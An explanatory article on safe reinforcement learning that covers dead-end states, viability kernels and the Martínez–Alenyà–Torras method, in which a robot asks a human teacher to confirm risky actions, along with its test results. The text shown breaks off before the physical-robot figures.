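# Safe reinforcement learning that avoids dead-end states, with human confirmation of actions

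## What a dead-end state is and why learning robots fall into them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes safe RL as also keeping performance reasonable or respecting safety constraints, during training, after it, or both. In robotics, much of this work involves avoiding dead-end states, from which the robot can no longer finish its task or escape failure, whatever it does next. Some methods check each action automatically. Others use human confirmation, where a person approves or rejects a risky action before the robot carries it out.

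*Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2014) describes a simple case, an assembly task in which a robot arm has to put pegs into holes. If the arm grips a round peg badly, the peg falls and often rolls out of reach. The assembly then stays unfinished until somebody picks the peg up, even though nothing has broken.

### The peg as a Markov decision process

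RL researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the chosen action. It has five parts, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states (peg on the table, peg in the hole, peg on the floor) and $A$ the set of actions (place the peg, stand it upright). The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and its value is the discounted reward it can expect:

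$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Suppose a peg is lying on its side. Placing it directly works 80% of the time; otherwise it rolls onto the floor, where every action is worth 0. Standing it upright first takes one extra step, always works, and raises the chance of a good placement to 98%. With a reward of 1 for a peg in the hole and $\gamma = 0.95$, placing the peg directly is worth 0.80, and standing it up first is worth $0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 0.93. A robot that knew $T$ would always stand the peg up first, but a learning robot has to discover those percentages, partly through attempts that drop the peg.

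### Three meanings of "dead end"

Researchers use the term, and several near-synonyms, for situations that can differ a good deal.

In planning, a dead end is usually a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines $P^*(s)$ as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the goal from state $s$, and calls $s$ a dead end if $P^*(s) = 0$. Under this strict definition, a state with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is not a dead end, though most people running a robot would treat it as one.

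In safe RL, a dead end more often means a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that keeps choosing actions after reaching a dead end but arrives at an undesired final state whatever it does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts all states into failure states, where the harm has already happened; dead-end states, which lead to failure under every policy; and safe states.

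A third group of papers focuses on whether the robot can get back to where it started. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on ergodicity, the property that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed this property, which most physical systems lack. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls a state irreversible if the robot cannot return from it to its starting states without outside help.

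The three conditions can hold separately. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a walking robot whose way to its target is blocked by obstacles. The robot can't reach the target, but it can still avoid ever falling over. The paper also describes a toy spaceship with five states, the fifth being a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but no thruster setting will save it. In state 3 one action still keeps it from ever crashing, but it can no longer climb back to states 1 and 2. An irreversible move can also be sensible. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a valley with no ski lift, which a careful skier avoids, but a skier who is sleeping in the valley that night has good reason to go down.

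| Situation | Goal reachable | Failure avoidable | Start regainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg out of reach, nothing broken | no | yes | no |
| Walking robot cut off from its target, way back open | no | yes | yes |
| Skier whose goal is the valley without a lift | yes | yes | no |
| Car too close to an obstacle to brake | no | no | no |

The simplest usage is to call a state a "dead-end state" if the robot can no longer reach its goal or can no longer avoid failure, and an "irreversible state" if it cannot return to an earlier state. The difference matters in practice because a method that forbids every irreversible action would stop a robot from gluing two parts together even when that is its job.

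### The viability kernel and the car that cannot stop

Zhang and colleagues and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) both use the example of the car in the last row. If the car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 40 metres. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car is in a dead-end state even though it hasn't hit anything yet. With the brakes fully on, it hits the obstacle two seconds later at 10 metres per second. A controller that makes ten decisions a second has twenty decisions left, and none of them can prevent the collision.

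So it is not enough to require, step by step, that the next state not be a failure state. As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) puts the problem, that requirement can become impossible to satisfy later on. What the controller needs is the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can be avoided for ever. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, write it, for a set $X_C$ of failure states, as

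$$X_V = \{\, x : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ gives } \mathbb{P}[X_t \notin X_C] = 1 \text{ for all } t > 0 \,\}$$

For the car, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. Every state outside it has already failed or will fail in finite time. But the state with the peg on the floor is inside the kernel, because nothing there will ever break. The kernel accounts only for failure, so it excludes states where the goal has become unreachable only if the designer counts being stuck as a failure.

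If the transition function is known, a computer can find the kernel by elimination. The procedure in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) starts with all state-action pairs that do not fail immediately. It removes the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining action, and repeats this until nothing changes. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the intermediate sets. The $k$-th set contains the states from which some policy stays safe for the next $k$ steps, and the sets shrink towards the kernel as $k$ grows. The car at 30 metres is in the tenth set but not in the twentieth. A check that covers only the next second would therefore label this car safe even though it is already certain to crash.

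Practical methods mostly use an approximation of this kind. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the system stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $T$ steps. This is enough only if $T$ is longer than the delay between entering a dead end and failing. Thomas and colleagues make this condition explicit by assuming that failure follows a dead end within some fixed number of steps $H^*$. This is reasonable for a car, since $H^*$ is no more than the time it takes to stop.

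### Why ordinary RL makes the same mistake again

Elimination requires the transition function, which the learning robot lacks. Ordinary RL learns the value of states by visiting them. Thomas and colleagues observe that algorithms without a predictive model must commit some violations before they learn to avoid any, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) still describes the standard methods as dependent on direct visits.

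One visit is rarely enough, either, because the blame has to travel backwards. In Q-learning, a common RL algorithm, the robot keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward follows if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ the new state. Take the car again, with all estimates starting at zero and a penalty for a collision. After the first crash only the very last action looks bad. The state before it still looks harmless, because the formula judges a state by its *best* action, and the car has not yet tried the others there. Blame moves back one step only when the car has tried every action in a doomed state and found them all bad. The mistake that mattered, failing to brake at 40 metres, lies many such steps earlier. Real systems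 speed this up by replaying stored experience and by generalising between similar states, but the evidence they replay still comes from crashes.

The delay can vary. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) illustrates this with a small grid world in which a random number of steps can separate the dead end from a "death gate". Warnings are most useful in the states next to the dead end, where there may be one last chance to avoid it.

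A natural response is to make the penalty larger. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large it has to be if the agent pays $C$ at every step after a failure. An action that leads to failure can earn at most the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin, while a safe one earns at least the minimum $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action comes out ahead if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

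With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty per step needs to be just over 0.1 for a delay of 10 steps, about 1.7 for 100 steps, and about 151 for 500 steps. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, so it doesn't limit how many times the agent crashes before finding that policy.

A large penalty also doesn't help an agent that forgets. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, tested deep Q-networks, which store the Q-estimates in a neural network, on a game they called Adventure Seeker. A player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it came to always move uphill, and fell. Once the agent avoids the edge, falls disappear from its recent experience, so later updates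 overwrite what it had learned from them and the policy can drift back. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the network kept failing at a constant rate. Showing it the catastrophic states more often during training did not help.

A separate network that predicted whether a catastrophe was near did help. It was an early method similar to the learned risk scores now used to decide when a recovery policy takes over. Its success depended on how early it predicted danger. On Cart-Pole, training it on the five moves before a fall gave poor runs because the pole could no longer be saved by then. These are small systems from a decade ago, so we can infer little about current robots from their exact failure rates. The underlying problem remains, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* still aims to reduce the number of failures during training.

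### Why exploring less does not help

Robots explore partly by acting at random, and García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods ignore risk. But exploring too little can also keep a robot falling into dead ends. In the earlier example of the peg on its side, a robot that places the peg directly has about an even chance of succeeding three times in a row ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). If it then stops exploring, it never finds out that standing the peg up works better, and it keeps losing one peg in five. Martínez and colleagues identify this weakness in robots that learn from few experiences, which miss the safe action and repeatedly fall into the same dead end. Their planning robot therefore consults a teacher about suspect actions.

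Cautious exploration also fails when a distant reward lies beyond many dead ends, which Fatemi and colleagues call the bridge effect. If crossing a bridge takes ten steps and a random step falls off half the time, about one random attempt in a thousand gets across. A robot that makes fewer attempts falls less often, but it will probably never get across.

Random moves can even lead an agent to learn safer behavior. Massiani and colleagues recall a textbook exercise in which an agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes moves at random. Q-learning updates as if the agent will take the best action next, so it learns the short path along the edge. A related algorithm, SARSA, updates on the action the agent actually takes next. Because that action is sometimes random and could send the agent off the cliff, SARSA learns a safer route.

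The better remedy is to limit where the agent explores. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent try anything new as long as it has at least a chosen probability of getting home whenever someone recalls it. In their experiments, which included exploring Martian terrain, this agent explored better than agents without the restriction, presumably because it spent less time stuck.

### How to measure a method

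The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. The damage rate is the share that end in a failure state. Many papers instead count failures over all of training, which is often more informative because a robot that is safe by the end may have caused a lot of damage while learning.

Human effort needs its own measures. The intervention rate is the share of time steps during which a person is in control. Questions and demonstrations need separate counts, because showing the robot what to do takes longer than answering yes or no. Resets, in which a person or a script returns the scene to a starting state, also need counting. They take almost no effort in simulation, but on a real robot somebody has to walk over and fetch the peg. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that simulated agents are usually reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which hides dead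 ends because a stuck agent is soon back at the start.

A method can score very well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Here are invented results for four robots, each making 100 attempts of 100 steps. "Unplanned resets" are resets forced by a dead end.

| | Acts alone | Refuses risky actions | Asks before risky actions | Person can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
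| Damage rate | 6% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Intervention rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Questions | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Unplanned resets | 20 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The robot that refuses risky actions never breaks anything, but it leaves 40 assemblies unfinished. The robot that asks a person has an intervention rate of zero because nobody steers it, but someone has to answer 60 questions. Human takeover gives the highest success rate. Its 12% intervention rate understates the human effort, because the person must also watch the other 88% of the time to be ready to step in.

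Real experiments also show that improving one measure can leave another unchanged or make it worse. On the Atari game Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues' agent with a catastrophe predictor earned far more reward than the ordinary agent but lost lives about as often. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes a robot that tries to return to its starting position by itself and calls for a reset after $N$ failed attempts. Raising $N$ reduces the number of resets, but when a state really is irreversible, the robot stays stuck there longer without learning anything.

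## A planning robot that asks a teacher before a risky action

A robot that asks a person before risky actions has to work out which actions are risky, and a learning robot has only its own few attempts to judge from. Martínez and colleagues proposed a way to do this for the peg-assembly robot in their 2014 workshop paper. In *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015) changed the method so that the robot looks for a safer plan before it asks anyone. Martínez Martínez's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Learning relational models with human interaction for planning in robotics*, describes the method most fully. The method is a decade old and uses explicit rules, whereas many current robots use neural networks. Because the rules are explicit, people can trace each question the robot asks to one rule and one number.

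### REX-D, the learner underneath

The method extends REX-D (Relational Exploration with Demonstrations), a learner that Martínez, Alenyà and colleagues introduced in *Active Learning of Manipulation Sequences* (2014). A robot running REX-D starts without knowing any actions. A teacher demonstrates actions as the task calls for them, and the robot practises alone between demonstrations. A real arm can take several seconds or even minutes to perform an action, so it makes sense to do a lot of computing to save a few attempts.

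The robot describes the scene as a list of facts, such as "peg 1 is lying down" and "hole 2 is free", and treats anything not on the list as false. It describes its actions as rules. A rule has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold for the rule to apply, and several possible effects, each with a probability. With roughly the invented percentages of the earlier peg example, the rule for placing a peg that is lying down would be

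$$\text{place}(X,Y):\ \text{lying}(X) \wedge \text{free}(Y) \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} 0.80: & \text{in}(X,Y),\ \neg\text{free}(Y) \\ 0.19: & \text{outOfReach}(X) \\ 0.01: & \text{noise} \end{cases}$$

$X$ stands for any peg and $Y$ for any hole, so what the robot learns from an attempt with one peg also applies to the others. The noise effect groups rare outcomes that the rule doesn't describe separately. A second rule would cover placing an upright peg. The preconditions of an action's rules never overlap, so the planner never gets conflicting predictions for the same action.

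After every action, a learning program by Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling revises the rules. It scores each set of rules by how likely it makes the recorded experiences, minus a penalty for long preconditions. Its greedy search keeps making small improvements until none is left, which is fast but can settle on the wrong rules.

REX-D then needs to decide when it has tried an action often enough. It uses the count

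$$k(s,a) = |E(r_{s,a})|$$

where $r_{s,a}$ is the rule that applies to action $a$ in state $s$, and $E(r)$ is the set of recorded experiences that rule $r$ covers. The action counts as known once $k$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$, which the experiments set at 2 or 3. If the robot is in a state where some action is still below the threshold, it tries the action with the lowest count. If every action is known, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. If the planner finds nothing, the robot requests a demonstration. The teacher chooses the best next action, gives its name and the objects involved, and moves the arm through it.

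Martínez, Alenyà and Torras explain in *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations* why a demonstration is worth much more than a random attempt. When an action fails because a precondition is missing, the robot can't tell which one it was. Suppose that opening a box depends on six facts, each of which may have to be true or false. In the worst case, the robot has to try all $2^6 = 64$ combinations before the box opens once. After a single success, it can find out which facts matter by reversing them one at a time, in six more trials. With 16 facts, the worst case is 65,536 attempts to get the first success, followed by 16 more trials. Real tasks need far fewer attempts than these worst cases because most facts don't affect a given action.

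The low threshold also causes the problem that the dead-end method is meant to fix. Because REX-D counts experiences per rule, two situations that the current rules don't distinguish share one count, and the robot may never try the action in one of them. Martínez and colleagues show this with Triangle Tireworld, a planning task from the 2008 International Probabilistic Planning Competition. A car has to drive to a destination, and each drive may give it a flat tyre. There are spare tyres along the long route but not the short one. If the car doesn't get a flat near a spare while exploring, it never learns that tyres can be changed. It then takes the risky short route every time, like the earlier robot that never tried standing the peg up.

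### When the planner finds no plan

The planner can fail because the robot hasn't learned a rule that would give it a way out, or because the robot is in a dead-end state. The planner's output is the same in both cases. Martínez and colleagues describe a robot that reports "I don't know how to remove a flatTire()". If there is a spare, the teacher can demonstrate how to change the tyre. If the robot instead reports that it can't remove the fact "the table is broken", and the task needs the table, there is nothing to demonstrate and the teacher signals a dead end.

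So the first human judgement in the method is a diagnosis, made after the harm. Asking a person for this seems sensible, because someone standing next to the robot can usually see whether a peg is out of reach, while a robot with incomplete rules can only find out by trying more actions. *Active Learning of Manipulation Sequences* also describes a mode without this step, in which the system watches a person do the assembly and reports a dead end whenever it finds no plan. By then the system has already learned the task, so a missing rule is less likely to be the reason.

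REX-D can also try to repair its rules before it calls the teacher. It takes a precondition that blocks every plan and replaces it with another fact from the current state. If the altered rules explain past experience about as well as the old ones and also produce a plan, the robot adopts them. This saves demonstrations, but in one of the test problems the new plans sometimes led the robot into a dead end that a demonstration would have avoided.

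### Planning excuses

Once the teacher has signalled a dead end, the robot has to find its cause. Most facts about the state, such as the colour of a block or the position of an unneeded peg, are irrelevant. To find the relevant ones, the method uses planning excuses, a tool from *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010). A planning excuse is a small change to the starting state that would make the task solvable. In the paper's example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. If the door were unlocked, the robot could do the job. An excuse may not change facts that belong to the goal, since otherwise "the table is already tidy" would count as an excuse.

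There are usually several excuses, and Göbelbecker and colleagues rank them. For example, a robot in room 0 has to get to room 1, but the door is locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, which is also locked, and the key to room 2 is in room 1.

- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to room 0 would solve the problem, but moving either one is enough.
- A good excuse is an acceptable one that no other excuse explains. "The door to room 1 is unlocked" is a poor excuse, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key. "The key is in room 0" is better. (If two excuses explain each other in a circle, both can count as good.)
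- A perfect excuse is the cheapest good one, according to costs that the designer assigns to the facts.

In the worst case, finding an excuse is as hard as planning, provided the number of new objects the excuse may introduce is limited. The search therefore works backwards from the goal through the rules, collects facts on which the goal depends, and keeps mainly those the robot cannot bring about. The planner then tests these candidates.

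If $s$ is the state in which the robot is stuck and $s_\varphi$ the state after the excuse has changed it, the guilty facts are those on which the two states differ:

$$D_\varphi = s \,\triangle\, s_\varphi$$

A car stranded with a flat tyre could drive on if the tyre weren't flat, so $D_\varphi$ contains only the fact "flat tyre". For the assembly robot, $D_\varphi$ would contain "peg out of reach".

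The method depends heavily on this step, and the ranking can put the wrong fact first. Suppose the stranded car has already learned how to change a tyre. By the same reasoning as with the locked door, "there is a spare tyre here" is then a better excuse than "the tyre is not flat", because with a spare the car could fix the flat itself. But driving doesn't cause spare tyres to be missing, so the method would not identify the drive as the cause of the dead end. Martínez Martínez acknowledges that dead-end avoidance is only as good as the excuses, and that the procedure of Göbelbecker and colleagues was made for actions whose outcomes are certain. To use it with uncertain actions, REX-D ignores low-probability effects when it works out which facts depend on which.

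*Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning* (2023) also uses excuses, to shorten the demonstrations a person gives a robot. The robot searches for the smallest change that would let it finish the task with the skills it has, and the person then demonstrates only how to make that change.

### From guilty facts to a question

In the thesis version, the robot keeps a library of dangerous facts. Each entry pairs a fact with an accepted risk, which starts at 0. Whenever the learner revises the rules, the robot marks a rule as dangerous if its effects include one of these facts. It doesn't explore with a marked rule unless the rule's chance of producing the dangerous fact is below the accepted risk.

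The main check takes place when the planner proposes an action whose rule is marked:

1. The robot simulates each possible effect of the action and runs the planner from the state that would result.
2. If the planner finds no way to the goal from one of these states, the robot adds the probability of that effect to the expected risk of each dangerous fact in it.
3. If no expected risk is higher than the accepted risk, the robot carries out the action.
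4. Otherwise it removes the rule from its model and plans again. If a new plan turns up, that plan goes through the same check.
5. If there is no other plan, the robot tells the teacher what it intends to do. The teacher either confirms the action or demonstrates a safer one, which the robot adds to its rules.

For a dangerous fact $\ell$, an effect $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the resulting state $s'_i$, the expected risk is

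$$d'_\ell = \sum_{i\,:\;\ell \,\in\, \text{effect } i,\ \text{no plan from } s'_i} p_i$$

When the teacher confirms the action, the accepted risk $d_\ell$ of each dangerous fact involved becomes

$$d_\ell \leftarrow \max(d_\ell,\; d'_\ell + \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Without this update, a robot whose task always carries some risk would ask the same question for ever.

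The car example uses a simplified map and the 35% chance of a flat that Martínez and colleagues used. The short route goes from A through B to the goal, and B has no spare tyre. The long route goes through C and D, which both have spares. On its first trip, the car takes the short route and gets a flat at B. The planner finds no plan, the teacher signals a dead end, and "flat tyre" enters the library with an accepted risk of 0.

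On the next trip the planner again proposes driving to B. The robot simulates both effects: with probability 0.65 the car arrives with good tyres and can drive on, and with probability 0.35 it arrives with a flat and the planner finds no way to continue. The expected risk of 0.35 is above 0, so the robot looks for another plan. It finds none, because a single rule covers all drives and the car can't move without it, so the robot asks the teacher. If the teacher confirms the drive and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the accepted risk rises to 0.36 and the robot won't ask about that drive again. If the teacher instead demonstrates the drive to C, the car takes the long route, where it eventually gets a flat next to a spare. The robot then has no plan, so it requests a demonstration and learns to change a tyre.

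That last lesson makes most of the questions unnecessary. When the robot simulates a flat at C, it now finds a plan (change the tyre and drive on), so the expected risk is 0. Even without the teacher's advice, there is also reason for the planner to choose the long route, which gets the car to the goal almost every time, while the short one succeeds 65% of the time. A question is therefore often most valuable for the new action the robot learns from it, since a plain yes teaches the robot much less.

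### How the 2014 version differs

| | Workshop paper, 2014 | Thesis, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot records after a dead end | the rules that can cause it | the guilty facts |
| What the accepted risk belongs to | a rule | a fact |
| First response to a risky plan | ask the teacher | look for another plan |
| Exploring with a marked rule | never | only below the accepted risk |

When the robot already knows a safer action, it can avoid some questions by looking for another plan first. For example, directly placing a peg that is lying down carries a risk of about 20%. In the 2014 version, the robot would ask the teacher about this action even if it had already learned to stand pegs up. In the later version, it drops the rule for placing a peg that is lying down, finds the plan that stands the peg up first, and carries out that step without asking. It still asks before placing the upright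 peg, because the 2% risk is also above 0. If the teacher confirms, the accepted risk for "peg out of reach" rises to slightly more than 2%, and direct placement at 20% remains blocked.

Recording facts instead of rules also helps because the learner keeps rewriting the rules. If new experience splits a rule in two, the robot can use the library to mark both halves again. The library also works for actions the robot learns later. If a newly demonstrated action once causes a flat tyre, even where a spare makes it harmless, its rule gains that effect and the robot starts checking it.

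A single fact is still a crude description of a dead end, because a flat tyre is a dead end only where there is no spare. The method compensates by running the planner on every possible outcome each time. *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* (2022) addresses a similar problem and describes whole dead-end situations in a form that also applies to states and problems the agent has not met.

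### What the check can miss

The method does not prevent the robot from reaching a dead end the first time. It adds a fact to the library only after that fact has caused a dead end, and it adds an effect to a rule only after the learner has seen that effect happen. A designer could put "cup broken" in the library in advance, but the robot would still have to break a cup with a given action before its rule for that action included breakage. Martínez and colleagues claim only that the robot avoids falling *repeatedly* into the same dead ends. That is good enough for a dropped peg, which somebody can pick up, but not for tasks where a single failure is unacceptable.

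The robot may also miss rare accidents. If a peg falls once in 200 placements, the learner may well assign the fall to the noise effect, which doesn't specify an outcome, so the robot can't simulate the fall. The check also doesn't add up risks over a whole trip. If a route has two stops without a spare tyre and each drive carries a 35% risk, an accepted risk of 36% allows both drives, even though the chance of getting stranded somewhere along the way is $1 - 0.65^2$, or about 58%.

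Unlike when the robot is really stuck, no teacher in a simulated future can tell it whether there is no way out or its rules are just missing one, so it treats every planning failure as a dead end. A missing rule therefore leads to an unnecessary question, which takes some of the teacher's time and may produce a useful demonstration. An overly optimistic rule is more dangerous. If the rules wrongly allow the robot to change a tyre without a spare, it finds a plan from every simulated flat, calculates a risk of 0, and drives to B without asking.

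The weakest part of the design is probably that when the teacher confirms one action in one state, the robot raises the accepted risk of the fact in every state. This does little damage with the pegs, because the safe and unsafe placements have different probabilities, but with the car the probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher has sent the car to C, and the robot, which can't yet change a tyre, asks whether it may drive on to D. The teacher knows that D has a spare and correctly says yes. The accepted risk for a flat tyre is now 0.36. If the car finishes this trip without a flat, the robot still hasn't learned to change a tyre, and on the next trip the planner prefers the short route (by the robot's current model, it has a 65% chance of success, against $0.65^2$, or 42%, for the long one). The drive to B has a risk of 0.35, so the robot no longer asks about it, although this is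 where the teacher's answer was needed.

This follows from the update formula, and the 2014 version has the same problem because all drives share one rule. Success rates still rose in the simulations, presumably because a car on the long route soon gets a flat and learns to change it. Applying an accepted risk only to similar states would fix the problem, but the robot would ask more questions. Letting the robot lower an accepted risk would also help, but the formula takes a maximum, so the value never goes down.

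Martínez and colleagues assume that the teacher always chooses the best action, but they say REX-D also works with an imperfect teacher as long as the demonstrations still reach the goal. The robot may learn a worse policy, but it keeps exploring and requesting demonstrations until it can complete the task. They add that programming a good policy by hand takes much longer than demonstrating parts of it, even for someone who knows the best policy. This is a fair defence of demonstrations, which the robot can improve on with later experience. It doesn't apply to confirmations, because a mistaken yes permanently raises the risk the robot accepts, and people who approve actions do make mistakes.

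The teacher also has to wait for the robot to ask, and the method gives them no way to step in if they see the gripper closing badly on a peg. Martínez Martínez lists this as a limitation and would like to let the teacher choose whether to watch the robot and offer advice or ignore it until it asks for help. The authors say that not having to monitor the robot all the time is an advantage over earlier systems.

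Finally, the method assumes full observability, meaning that the robot always has a complete and correct list of the relevant facts. On the real arm, this required objects that are easy to tell apart and at least two cameras tracking them from different angles. An excuse can only include facts in the robot's vocabulary. If pegs fall because the gripper holds them a few degrees off centre, and no fact describes a bad grip, the learner can only record that placing a peg sometimes fails. Adding facts helps up to a point, but each fact is either true or false, so a quantity such as an angle must be split into categories, and the number of possible states grows quickly. The workshop paper leaves hidden facts to future work. The search for excuses would then have to consider causes the robot has not observed, and the planner would have to handle uncertainty about the current state as well as the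 outcomes of actions.

### V-MIN: asking when the expected reward is too low

*V-MIN* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2015) uses a different trigger for requesting help. The teacher sets a minimum expected reward, $V_{\min}$, and the robot requests a demonstration whenever neither its known actions nor further exploration is expected to reach it. The planner's model includes "ask the teacher" as an action worth exactly $V_{\min}$, which the planner chooses when nothing else is worth more. If reaching the goal is worth 1, the short route in the tyre example is worth 0.65. A robot with $V_{\min} = 0.6$ takes that route, while one with $V_{\min} = 0.9$ keeps requesting demonstrations until it has learned the long route. The teacher can start with a low value and raise it until the robot performs well enough. The robot therefore requests help with slow or clumsy plans as well as dangerous ones,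 and it needs no library of dangerous facts. But it never asks the teacher to confirm a particular action, and a dead end matters only because it lowers the expected reward, so a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

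## What the teacher-confirmation method achieved in tests

Martínez, Alenyà and Torras tested the confirmation method on three tasks between 2014 and 2016: the car that may get a flat tyre, the peg assembly, and a robot arm that clears dishes from a table. Each time they compared it with standard REX-D, which also requests a demonstration when it finds no plan but never checks whether a plan is dangerous. Since both methods use a teacher, the tests measure what the danger check adds.

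### Driving with a 35% chance of a flat tyre

In the simulated Triangle Tireworld, Martínez and colleagues let each robot attempt the trip 30 times, starting with no knowledge of any action, and repeated the experiment 2,500 times. By the 15th attempt, 98% of the robots with the danger check reached the destination, compared with 88% of the standard robots. The robots with the check needed about one extra demonstration each. With 2,500 runs, both percentages are accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

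These averages probably mix two kinds of robot. Robots that have learned to change a tyre take the long road and almost always arrive, while those that haven't take the short road and arrive 65% of the time. If there are only these two kinds, dividing the failure rate by 0.35 gives the share stuck on the short road, which is about 34% of the standard robots and 6% of those using teacher confirmation. By this estimate, the method makes little difference to most robots but corrects most of those that would have kept taking the short road. Most standard robots do well because, as Martínez and colleagues explain in the REX-D paper, the teacher's first demonstrations already follow the roads with spare tyres. Some of the remaining 6% may be robots whose teacher approved a drive on the long road, which also raised the accepted risk for the short one.

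Martínez Martínez reports the same figures in the thesis for a later version of the method, in which the robot looks for another plan before asking the teacher. That step can hardly matter in Tireworld, because one rule covers all drives, so the figures can't show how many questions the later version saves.

### An assembly with one peg lying flat

The second task was the Cranfield benchmark, a standard assembly test in which a robot fits pegs, a separator, a shaft and a pendulum between two faceplates. The square pegs must go in before the separator, the shaft before the pendulum, and the front faceplate last. For the first ten attempts, all the pegs stood upright, so the robot did not need to learn how to stand one up. From the 11th attempt on, one peg lay flat. The robot could still place it directly, but the peg might fall and roll away.

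Standard REX-D handles this badly because placing the peg directly sometimes works, so the planner always has a plan and the robot never requests the demonstration it needs. Martínez and colleagues had also laid a peg flat in an earlier experiment, but there direct placement always failed. The robot soon ran out of plans, requested a demonstration and learned to stand the peg up. Nothing in that version could roll out of reach, and the robot completed every assembly.

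The danger check prompts the robot to make the missing request. In 500 simulated runs, robots with the check reached a success rate above 90% within 11 attempts (presumably counted from the change, since the flat peg first appears in the 11th). They needed 0.9 extra demonstrations on average. Martínez and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they show the standard robot's success rate only as a curve and give no figure to compare with the 90%. They also ran the method on a real two-faceplate assembly and published videos, but did no systematic trials there.

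In the simulated tests, the teacher was a program that knew the true probabilities and always demonstrated an optimal action. The REX-D paper argues that a human teacher would have produced the same results, but that is true only if the human never makes a mistake. Mistakes matter most in confirmations, because the robot can't undo an action confirmed by mistake. A run with a teacher who is wrong 5% of the time would have been easy to simulate and informative.

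The cost figures also count demonstrations only, and neither the workshop paper nor the thesis says how many actions the teacher had to confirm.

### Clearing a table with a real arm

Of the three tests, only the tableware test has figures from a physical robot. An arm with a gripper had to take two plates, two cups and a spoon to the kitchen, tracking them with a depth camera on the ceiling. The arm could put one object on another, put an object back on the table, or carry all the stacks away. A plate could fall if it was on top of a cup or a spoon, and so could a cup on top of a spoon. The dishes were plastic, and a dish counted as broken if it fell from a considerable height.

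The reward scheme works as follows:

- Each stacking or unstacking action costs 0.05.
- Carrying the stacks to the kitchen costs 1 per stack, plus 5 for each broken object.
- Clearing the table earns 5.

If all five objects start out separately, a single pile takes four stacking actions and earns $5 - 4 \times 0.05 - 1 = 3.80$. Two piles take three actions and earn $5 - 3 \times 0.05 - 2 = 2.85$. Joining the last two piles is therefore worth 0.95, provided nothing falls. If joining them breaks one object with probability $q$, the robot should do it only when

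$$0.95 > 5q, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 0.19$$

If an accident also costs the robot the 5 points for clearing the table, the limit drops to about 0.095.

That is why the more careful robot sometimes leaves two piles. If it has put a cup on each plate, moving one pile onto the other would set a plate on a cup, which is unstable. The robot loses one point for leaving a second pile, and it can accept that rather than risk losing five or more.

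Martínez Martínez trained one model with the danger check and one without, each over eight learning episodes, and then ran each model 15 times. The percentages in the thesis correspond to these counts:

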